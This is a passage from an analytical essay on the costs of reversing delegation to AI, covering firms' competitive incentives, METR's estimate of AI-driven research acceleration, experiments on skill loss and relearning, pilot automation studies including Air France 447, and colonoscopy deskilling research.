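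Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as review and release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight, a simple version of their production function is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

*Y* is output, *X* is the AI-assisted work and *H* is the human effort at the next stage, with each starting at 1. Doubling *X* raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of AI-assisted work raises output by only 26%, because human effort stays at 1.

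How much a firm loses by going back therefore depends on how many stages AI has taken over. While people remain the bottleneck, a firm that gives up AI loses less than the coding figures suggest. But its rivals have a strong incentive to remove the bottleneck, as the company in He and colleagues' study did with review. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises organizations to find where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help. Each firm that follows this advice makes it harder for itself to go back and increases what other firms would lose by doing so.

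Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four marketplaces but no increase in the total use of new apps in the three months after launch. An app company that gave up AI could still be worse off. If the total number of users stays the same, a company that releases fewer apps may lose users to one that releases more, which is the loss *G* in the insurers' game. The study does not measure how many users move between companies. Some employers evidently expect this loss to be large, since the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools.

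### What an AI laboratory would give up

Competitive pressure may be greatest among the companies that build AI. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

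These two numbers give a rough idea of what Anthropic would lose by returning to research without AI. If its old speed was 1 and its present speed is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the difference, and the speed without it would be 1.2. A year of work would then bring only as much progress as 7.2 months do now. The estimate of the acceleration itself ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Applying the 80% share to each gives:

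| Present speed (old speed = 1) | Speed without AI | Progress lost per year, in months at the present pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.02 | 0.9 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 2.7 |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 4.8 |
| 2.9 | 1.38 | 6.3 |

The 80% figure is open to dispute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company with more productive researchers will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this extra compute brings AI's share below 50%. In his model, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles its compute to match, progress doubles, whereas AI alone would have raised it by only 46%.

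But AI is harder to give up than its smaller share of the credit suggests. If the company in this example keeps its new computers and stops using AI, its speed falls from 2 to 2^0.45, or 1.37. It loses 32% of its progress, or almost four months' worth a year, because AI encouraged it to buy more computing power than its human researchers can use well.

All these figures assume that researchers could work without AI as well as they did before, which METR did not test. If their skills have faded, the initial loss would be larger. The public also cannot check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition between developers therefore makes the loss from going back harder to measure, as well as larger.

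The penalty for working without AI may grow. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) considers what would happen if the acceleration compounds. A laboratory working without AI would then fall further behind every year. A common rule could change this, as it does for the insurers. Tadepalli thinks his analysis favours regulation that limits research compute, which would restrain every laboratory it covered, so each would lose less by slowing down.

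### Markets with room for human work

The insurers' game leaves out several things that can make going back alone less costly. A regulator may already impose a common rule by requiring a manual fallback. Some public agencies have no direct competitors to lose customers to, though they still have budgets to meet. Reputation can also remove the trap, if an AI failure drives customers to the insurer that kept its handlers and this shifts more than $2 million a year in profit. That requires at least one insurer to still have handlers and customers to be able to tell which one does.

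The game also treats all customers alike, although some would pay more to deal with a person. Suppose they would pay an extra $3 million a year in total. If both insurers keep handlers, each gets $1.5 million of this, which is not enough to close the $2 million gap. But if only one insurer keeps handlers, it collects the full $3 million and earns $8 million, more than the $7 million it would earn by delegating too. One insurer then serves the customers who want people while the other delegates. Some firms that cut staff for AI have since rehired people, so the move back is possible in practice. In a market divided like this, the industry keeps some practised handlers who could teach others, but perhaps far too few to take over if the other insurer's AI fails.

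## Experiments on losing and regaining skills

The models of skill loss depend on guesses about how fast people forget and relearn. Experiments can measure some of this directly. Researchers give AI help to randomly chosen participants, take it away, and compare how well they perform alone with how well people who never had the help perform.

### Removing the AI after fifteen minutes

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In the first experiment, everyone worked through 15 fraction problems. The AI group had a chat assistant beside the first 12. It already had the solution to each problem, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. The second experiment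 added a short test beforehand, and the third used reading questions. Each session lasted about 13 to 15 minutes.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

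Pay did not depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. Skipped problems counted as unsolved. In each experiment, the difference in skip rates was about half the difference in solve rates, so up to half of the apparent loss of ability may come from people not trying. The difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

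The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm, for a reason Liu and colleagues point out. To drop people who could not do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left weak participants in the AI group but not in the control group. This could explain the entire result. If the excluded people would have solved none of the test problems, including them gives solve rates of 55% for the AI group and 54% for the control group.

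The second experiment fixed this by giving everyone three easy fraction problems before the AI appeared and excluding people who solved none of them. That removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and it was 7 points among people who had solved all three easy problems. On a three-problem test, 6 points is one extra failure for every five or six people.

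Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI changes people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels like more effort. A simpler explanation is that the control group had warmed up by working through 11 problems by hand, one of which came up again in the test, while many people in the AI group had been copying answers. Liu and colleagues tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so nobody knows whether the gap would last after a few unaided problems or a night's sleep.

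The researchers also asked the AI group in the second experiment how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems, and the 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, and more able or more determined people may have chosen hints, so these results don't establish that hints are safe or that answers are harmful. The 37 people who said they had not used the assistant at all solved 89%, against 77% in the control group. Since both groups had worked without AI, these 37 were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The groups' scores on the easy problems did not differ significantly, but there were only three, and easy problems do little to distinguish good participants from very good ones.

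### Students, programmers and puzzle solvers

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school to three ways of practising mathematics. One group used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 that gave answers, another used a tutor version that gave hints prepared with teachers' input, and the third had only their books and notes. The trial lasted four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site.

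The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutor version raised them by 127%. In the exam that followed, without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than students who had practiced with only books and notes. The tutor version largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better in the exam than the students without AI. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have thought both versions worked very well.

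Employers could make the same mistake. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), an experiment with a disc game, people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it, with a correlation of −0.31. The claims office's managers would therefore learn little from its output about what their handlers could still do alone.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a software library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant for two coding tasks, and then everyone took a quiz without it. The AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, as InfoQ (2026) reports. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

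The largest gap was in debugging, the skill of finding out why code fails. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the median programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors. If so, people who used the assistant got less practice in the skill they most need for catching an AI's mistakes. Average scores ranged from 24% to 86% depending on how people used the assistant, but the programmers chose their own approach, and the 86% comes from two people.

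In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the group told to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about a quarter of participants still broke the rule. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings. An organization that orders its staff to go back to working without AI may find the order just as hard to enforce.

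An experiment with logic puzzles found only weak evidence that people improve less when they can use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people put six objects in order from a set of clues. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, some could spend points to learn from AI where an object belonged, at a high or low price that was randomly assigned. Everyone then worked alone again. Speed improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute in the group without AI, 1.66 in the high-price group and 1.32 in the low-price group. The difference between the no-AI and low-price groups passes only a lenient statistical test, and all three groups ended up equally accurate.

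Wu and colleagues put more weight on another finding: people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help improved more. The number of requests made no difference once the researchers allowed for initial ability. This fits the idea that AI does harm when it replaces thinking, but they acknowledge that it is a correlation. People who like puzzles may both think for longer and learn faster.

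### Experiments in which AI helped

Other experiments found that people learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it for the essay task scored 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though this difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cheating may explain some of the first gain, which shrinks by nearly half when students who admitted breaking the rules are excluded, but nobody broke the rules in the second session.

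Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 earlier randomized experiments that tested students without AI after they had studied with it. On average, studying with AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The worst result, −0.19, came from Bastani and colleagues' ordinary chatbot. The pool excludes working professionals and adults from online panels, so it leaves out both Liu's participants and Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

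These results are compatible if the effect depends on what the AI replaces. Contractor and Reyes's students all spent about the same time on the task, and those with AI wrote less and read more. Liu's participants could learn fractions only by doing them, and the assistant did them instead. Six experiments, also collected by Contractor and Reyes, give much stronger evidence for the advantage of hints than a comparison of people who chose hints for themselves. In these experiments, researchers gave everyone the same AI and randomly varied how they steered people to use it. Steering learners away from ready-made answers raised later test scores in four of the six, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

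### From learning less to losing a skill

Nearly all these experiments measure learning that people missed over minutes or weeks, so they are evidence about never-skilling. None of them tested whether people who had done a job for ten years could take it back after an AI had done it for five. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a longer experiment, though at four weeks it was still short compared with a career. Participants discussed claims with an AI and became less accurate on new items immediately after using it.

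AI may also affect experts' skills differently from beginners'. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior lawyers. Perhaps the senior lawyers could judge the drafts and learn from the good ones. If the same is true in other fields, AI could improve the skills of today's experts and still leave nobody to replace them.

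Research on skill decay covers longer gaps. Researchers usually train people, leave them without practice and then test them again. An older meta-analysis of 53 articles found almost no loss immediately after training but a loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person by then scored lower than about 92% of newly trained people. Cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones, and tasks that demand accuracy faded faster than tasks that demand speed. Deciding insurance claims is cognitive work that depends on accuracy, so it belongs with the skills that fade fastest. But people retained everyday tasks better than artificial ones, so laboratory studies may overstate how quickly people forget how to do their jobs.

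There is no standard time after which a skill is lost. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a review, found that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. In one study it covered, trainee surgeons completely lost a simulated shoulder technique after six months without using it. In another, anaesthetists kept 80% of their airway skills.

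Most of this research also concerns novices or recent graduates. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found very little data on senior physicians, and few studies whose main aim was to measure decay. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer meta-analysis of 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews relied mostly on short periods without practice. Simulator tests of airline pilots come closer to measuring skill loss in experts.

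### Why relearning is faster than learning

A poor score after a long break does not mean that someone has to start again. In the 1880s the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and then timed himself learning the same lists again. He needed less time on the second occasion, even for syllables he could no longer recall. Psychologists call the difference savings:

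savings = (original learning time − relearning time) / original learning time

Someone who first needed 100 hours to learn a task and now needs 40 has savings of 60%.

Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, measured relearning in 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification a year earlier and had barely practised since. When retested, the students had kept an estimated 76% of the speed they gained on the course, 68% of the reduction in errors and 60% of the improvement in quality. They then rested for about five minutes and repeated the task.

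After a single attempt of about 34 minutes, their speed returned to its level at the end of the eight-hour course, which implies that relearning took roughly 93% less time than the original training. Quality recovered only partly. The students still made a median of five more errors than after the course, though that difference was not statistically significant. An organization that judged its returning staff by their speed might therefore put them back to work too early.

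These students were beginners at a fairly simple task, and Schildt and colleagues warn that people might not regain harder skills so easily. The students had also warmed up before the original test but not before the one a year later, so the lack of a warm-up may explain part of their apparent loss and recovery.

The mathematical models do not account for savings. In Park and colleagues' equations, as in Huang and Vishnoi's, the speed of recovery depends only on present skill, so a lapsed expert and a beginner with the same score improve at the same rate. Savings should make the expert improve faster. The models may therefore overstate reversal time where people have lost a skill, but not where they never had it, because beginners have no earlier learning to draw on. For the claims office in year five, this makes former handlers much more valuable than new recruits. The office would have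 to find them and persuade them to return, which becomes less likely every year as they retire or settle into other work.

### Could AI tutors speed up the return?

AI could make relearning faster than it has ever been. A tutor available at any hour could teach recruits from old case files and explain each mistake. If this sufficiently shortened the time needed to take work back, delegation would become easier to undo as AI improved.

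AI can teach. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a university physics course in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from active learning in class. In one of the trials that Contractor and Reyes pooled, eight weeks of lessons that partly used Google's Gemini raised mathematics scores in Sierra Leone by 0.26 standard deviations. Dental students who trained for a week with both ChatGPT and videos did 0.67 standard deviations better on a practical test in virtual reality, so the benefit extends beyond written exams.

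But these trials do not show that AI teaches faster than a good human teacher. Contractor and Reyes cite an average gain of 0.29 standard deviations from structured human tutoring, compared with their own average of 0.19 for AI. The two averages come from different kinds of study, so comparing them doesn't show which is better. AI's clearer advantage is the number of people it can teach. Software can teach all 54 recruits at once, while the six remaining handlers cannot each give individual lessons to nine recruits and also decide claims.

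In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, one session without AI raised test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added 0.28, or 27% more learning in the same time. If the claims office's recruits learned 27% faster throughout, its reversal time would fall from 78 weeks to roughly 61. The office has only 14 weeks before its backlog becomes fatal, so training would have to be more than five times as fast. The students used GPT-4o, and newer models may teach much better, but they can also do more of the learner's work, which makes copying more tempting. Some of the 78 weeks also goes on hiring people and rebuilding procedures, which a tutor can do little to shorten.

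If the office is going back to human work because it no longer trusts its AI, a tutor built on the same model could teach recruits the errors that the managers want to remove. A different supplier's tutor would reduce this risk, but someone would still have to check its lessons, which requires the judgement the office has lost. If the office is going back because of a general outage, the tutor may be unavailable too.

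AI tutors look more useful for preserving skill before anything goes wrong, provided they gradually stop helping. *From Scaffolding to Internalization* (2026) compared two groups learning CPR, the emergency treatment for a stopped heart. One group had visual and physical guidance throughout, while the other had guidance that faded as they improved. The first group did better immediately after training, but the second did better on a later test without support. A claims office could use a tutor in the same way while its main system still works. Handlers would decide real claims themselves and get fewer hints as they improved. The office would have to pay them for those hours and test them without the tutor to see whether they had kept the skill.

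## Evidence from cockpits and control rooms

Airline pilots and the operators of power stations and chemical plants have for decades supervised machines that do their old jobs. Researchers have tested some of them, and these tests can show long-term effects on experts that experiments lasting a few weeks cannot. Pilots and operators also face much tighter deadlines. A flight crew may have less than a minute, compared with the 14 weeks the claims office had before its backlog became fatal.

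### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a psychologist about industrial plants. Bainbridge starts with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator loses the easy parts and keeps whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. He or she also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

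Taking over from an automated system requires practice that operators no longer get. A takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so it requires more skill than ordinary operation. Experienced operators adjust a process with a few small actions, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. Experts who have only monitored the process for years may have become inexperienced, and may not be able to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own corrections.

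Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in an emergency does not have that time.

Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. And if a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has little basis for overruling it. The claims office's managers had the same difficulty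 with wrong payments.

Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first people to supervise automated plants were "riding on their skills" from years of manual work, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. A manual fallback that works when a company tests it soon after automating may therefore fail once the first supervisors have left. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training.

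Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, having them practice in a simulator. But a simulator can't be programmed with faults that nobody has foreseen. At one automated plant she knew of, operators found their own remedy by switching the process to manual on the night shift when no managers were present.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

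Bainbridge drew on earlier experiments but did not measure how much skill operators had lost. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. The researchers took away different parts of the automation and counted errors large enough to matter, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

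The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, although only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off. While descending to the airport, the group missed 4 of 48 speed targets with the autopilot on and 7 of 48 with both aids off, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The pilots did worst with part of the automation still on. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 2 of 32 speed targets while flying entirely by hand, but 12 of 32 while steering by hand with the flight director and automatic thrust on. People may sometimes find it harder to take back part of a task from automation than to take back all of it.

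The pilots did much worse at the mental work. Without the computer that normally follows the route, only one of the 16 avoided a significant navigation error. Seven missed or misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. None of the 16 practised this older method of navigation in their normal flying.

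The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have identified the fault:

| Faulty instrument | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

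In the airspeed test, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with confusing instrument readings did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

These results show that serious errors of this kind are common even among very experienced pilots. They are weaker evidence that automation caused the errors, because the study had no earlier scores for the same pilots and no comparison group who flew without automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, but with only 16 pilots the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. A sample this small can also miss rarer problems. If one airline pilot in ten had lost some skill, a random group of 16 would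 include none of them about 19% of the time.

A larger study, however, *Flying the Needles* (2016), tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument approach and concluded that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills. Both studies can be right, because pilots can lose precision without making the large errors that Casner and colleagues counted. Casner and colleagues also warned that their finding assumes thorough initial training in hand flying and might not apply to pilots who train with less of it. Bainbridge had the same worry about the next generation of supervisors.

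Recent evidence suggests that the next generation of pilots may get less practice at flying by hand. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of just over 20 airlines, presented by the training specialist Sunjoo Advani. About 30% of respondents said they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. According to comments in the survey, less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones, and some pilots avoid hand flying for fear that flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes. Respondents also commented that many airlines discourage or prohibit hand flying on passenger flights, although regulators encourage practice.

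Advani also reported that at one airline outside Europe, 25% to 30% of pilots began using the rudder heavily after switching off the autopilot on approach. Their landings were not necessarily bad. Neither the survey nor the rudder data can show that skills are getting worse, because the survey records managers' opinions and the rudder data come from one airline, with no earlier figures for comparison.

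### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigators set out what happened in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up.)

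The cockpit displays showed false speeds for about a minute at most. In less than a minute, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up and took the aircraft outside its safe flying range. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, with its engines working normally.

Much of what the BEA found about manual flying in the crash is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The pilot steered too forcefully from side to side and pulled the nose up sharply. Neither of the two copilots in the cockpit had any in-flight training in manual control or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Their only practice with stalls came in basic training and one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with advance warning. They could not have learned much on the job either, because the autopilot normally flies the cruise.

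The cockpit's design made the problem harder to understand, and better hand-flying skills would not have removed this confusion. The cockpit displayed no message that the speed readings disagreed. The flight director disappeared and came back several times, and may have led the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning also cut out when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the data they needed to detect a stall. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could therefore restart the warning, and raising the nose could stop it.

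Crew coordination also failed. The captain had gone to rest without clearly naming a deputy, and left the less experienced copilot at the controls. Air France did not train copilots to work as a pair without a captain. After the autopilot disconnected, the two copilots stopped telling each other clearly what they were trying to do. The captain returned about 90 seconds after the disconnection. The aircraft was already falling, and he never identified the stall.

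The BEA does not estimate how much each of these failures contributed. No accident report could do so reliably, because nobody can repeat the flight with a different crew or a better warning. Crash reports also leave out flights on which the crew took over successfully. The BEA partly addressed this by studying earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings. Those crews often did not follow the proper procedure and tended to treat stall warnings as false, but their aircraft stayed close to their intended paths. Poor diagnosis was therefore not unique to Flight 447, and it seldom led to disaster.

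Those flights had ended safely, so the manufacturer, airline and regulators concentrated on the probes and did not address why crews were ignoring the procedure. Air France fitted the first of its aircraft with a newer type of probe two days before the crash. Better probes make takeovers rarer without improving pilots' ability to handle them.

### Takeovers in control rooms

People can be slow to take over even when they have lost no skill. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. For half of them, the automation moved aircraft out of each other's way, while for the rest it only highlighted aircraft that might come too close. Both versions missed 6 of the 30 conflicts, which the students then had to find and resolve themselves. Students with the more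 powerful automation took longer.

They had practised the task by hand earlier in the same session, so they had hardly had time to forget it. The more likely explanation is that they were paying less attention to the aircraft. This matters for reversing a handover because an organization that has some warning can restore attention far more quickly than lost skill.

Researchers call the wider pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at taking over when it fails. Griffiths and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found this pattern across many experiments, but also note exceptions.

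Researchers dispute whether this trade-off holds for experts in realistic control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator and reported no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not properly tested the idea. Jamieson and Skraaning say their approach comes from twenty years of realistic simulator studies, and they doubt that general models predict much about such complex work.

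More experiments with experts could help settle this, but licensed nuclear operators have little time for them. *Real-Time Fatigue Monitoring Using sEMG and HRV Sensors for Industrial Operators*, a 2026 experiment on fatigue in nuclear control rooms, used 23 male college students instead. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has developed experiments that use novices and formerly licensed operators. Experiments with students can show how attention works, but students have no long-practised skill to lose. They also encounter failures far more often than real operators do. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, the automation failed twice every half hour, while Bainbridge's argument is mainly about systems that almost never fail.

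### Safer flights with a weaker fallback

Flying became much safer while airlines were automating their cockpits. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides passenger jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average rate of fatal accidents for each:

| Generation | Main technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (early 1980s) |
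| 2, from 1964 | More capable autopilots and automatic thrust | 1.11 (late 2000s) |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4, from 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 (2025) |

Automation is only one reason for the lower accident rates. The figures for the older generations come from earlier decades, and Airbus also credits better regulation, training and safety culture. A fairer comparison is between the two newest generations over the same ten years, and the newest still has less than a third of the other's accident rate. Airbus has a commercial interest in this result, since its aircraft made 79% of the newest generation's flights in 2025. Its figures leave out the Air India Boeing 787 crash that killed 260 people in June 2025, because investigators had not yet established the cause.

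Loss-of-control accidents, the kind that destroyed Flight 447, have become especially rare. Airbus's *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* reports that the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower in the newest generation of airliners than in the one before, and that the newest generation has had none in the past decade. Across the industry, IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted no loss-of-control accidents in 2025. It also found that fatal accidents of all kinds fell from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–2025. If pilots' manual skills have declined, the decline has not outweighed the other improvements in safety.

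But these figures do not show how well crews would manage without the automation. The accident rate depends on how often a crew has to rescue a flight as well as how often it fails to. An example with invented figures shows how the first can improve while the second gets worse:

| | Emergencies per million flights | Share that crews fail to handle | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
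| Before automation | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| With automation | 5 | 4% | 0.2 |
| Automation withdrawn | 100 | 4% | 4 |

In this example, automation cuts accidents by 80% even though crews become four times as likely to fail in an emergency, so an airline would be right to adopt it. If the airline later had to fly without automation, it would at first have four times as many accidents as before it automated, and 20 times as many as with automation. Crews would improve with practice, but passengers would be at risk in the meantime. The airline could avoid this by grounding its aircraft until crews had retrained, if it could survive that long without revenue.

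The example also shows why airlines might neglect the fallback. Large passenger and cargo jets now make roughly 35 million flights a year. At that volume, restoring crews to their old standard would prevent about five accidents a year while the automation kept working. If better automation cut emergencies to one per million flights, the same training would prevent only about one accident a year. An airline that values training only by the accidents it prevents in normal service will therefore have less reason to pay for it as the automation improves, even though its pilots get less practice and would be no safer if they had to fly without the automation. Casner told Inside Science that "the more capable the automation gets, the worse the problem gets", because pilots become less and less involved.

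## Field studies of doctors, programmers and trainees

AI reached hospitals and software companies much later than automation reached cockpits, so field studies there cover months of use instead of decades. But some researchers recorded how people worked before the AI arrived, which is an advantage over the studies of pilots.

The closest measurements come from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove, so this is a mild form of delegation.

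### Polish doctors on days without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines the work of 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021, the centres installed AI that came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the installation with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

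The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, which is the 21% relative fall that Park and colleagues used in their model. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in a hundred.

But the doctors may not have forgotten anything. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors had less time or were more tired. He also questioned whether such experienced people could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial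 Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the intestine, which could have shown whether they were hurrying.

*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (2026) provides some evidence from Montreal against tiredness as an explanation. In 820 examinations without AI, doctors found adenomas in 39.4% of their first three patients of the day and 40.9% of later ones. A longer working day therefore does not necessarily reduce detection, though three months of heavier work still might.

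The Polish doctors' results with AI are another reason to doubt that lost skill explains the drop in detection. On days when the AI was on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Lost skill could explain this only if it outweighed the AI's help, whereas a heavier workload or a change in patients would lower detection with or without AI. The gap between 25.3% and the 22.4% found on days without AI is also small enough that chance alone would produce one at least as large about a fifth of the time.

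The fall was also uneven across doctors. The five women had found adenomas in 37.5% of patients beforehand, and afterwards their rate matched the men's, at 22.4%. These five account for about two thirds of the drop in detections. Unusually good results often fall back towards the average even when nothing has changed, and Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the centres that started with the highest rates.

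### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of AI. Six of the doctors had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more.

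| | Poland, experienced | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
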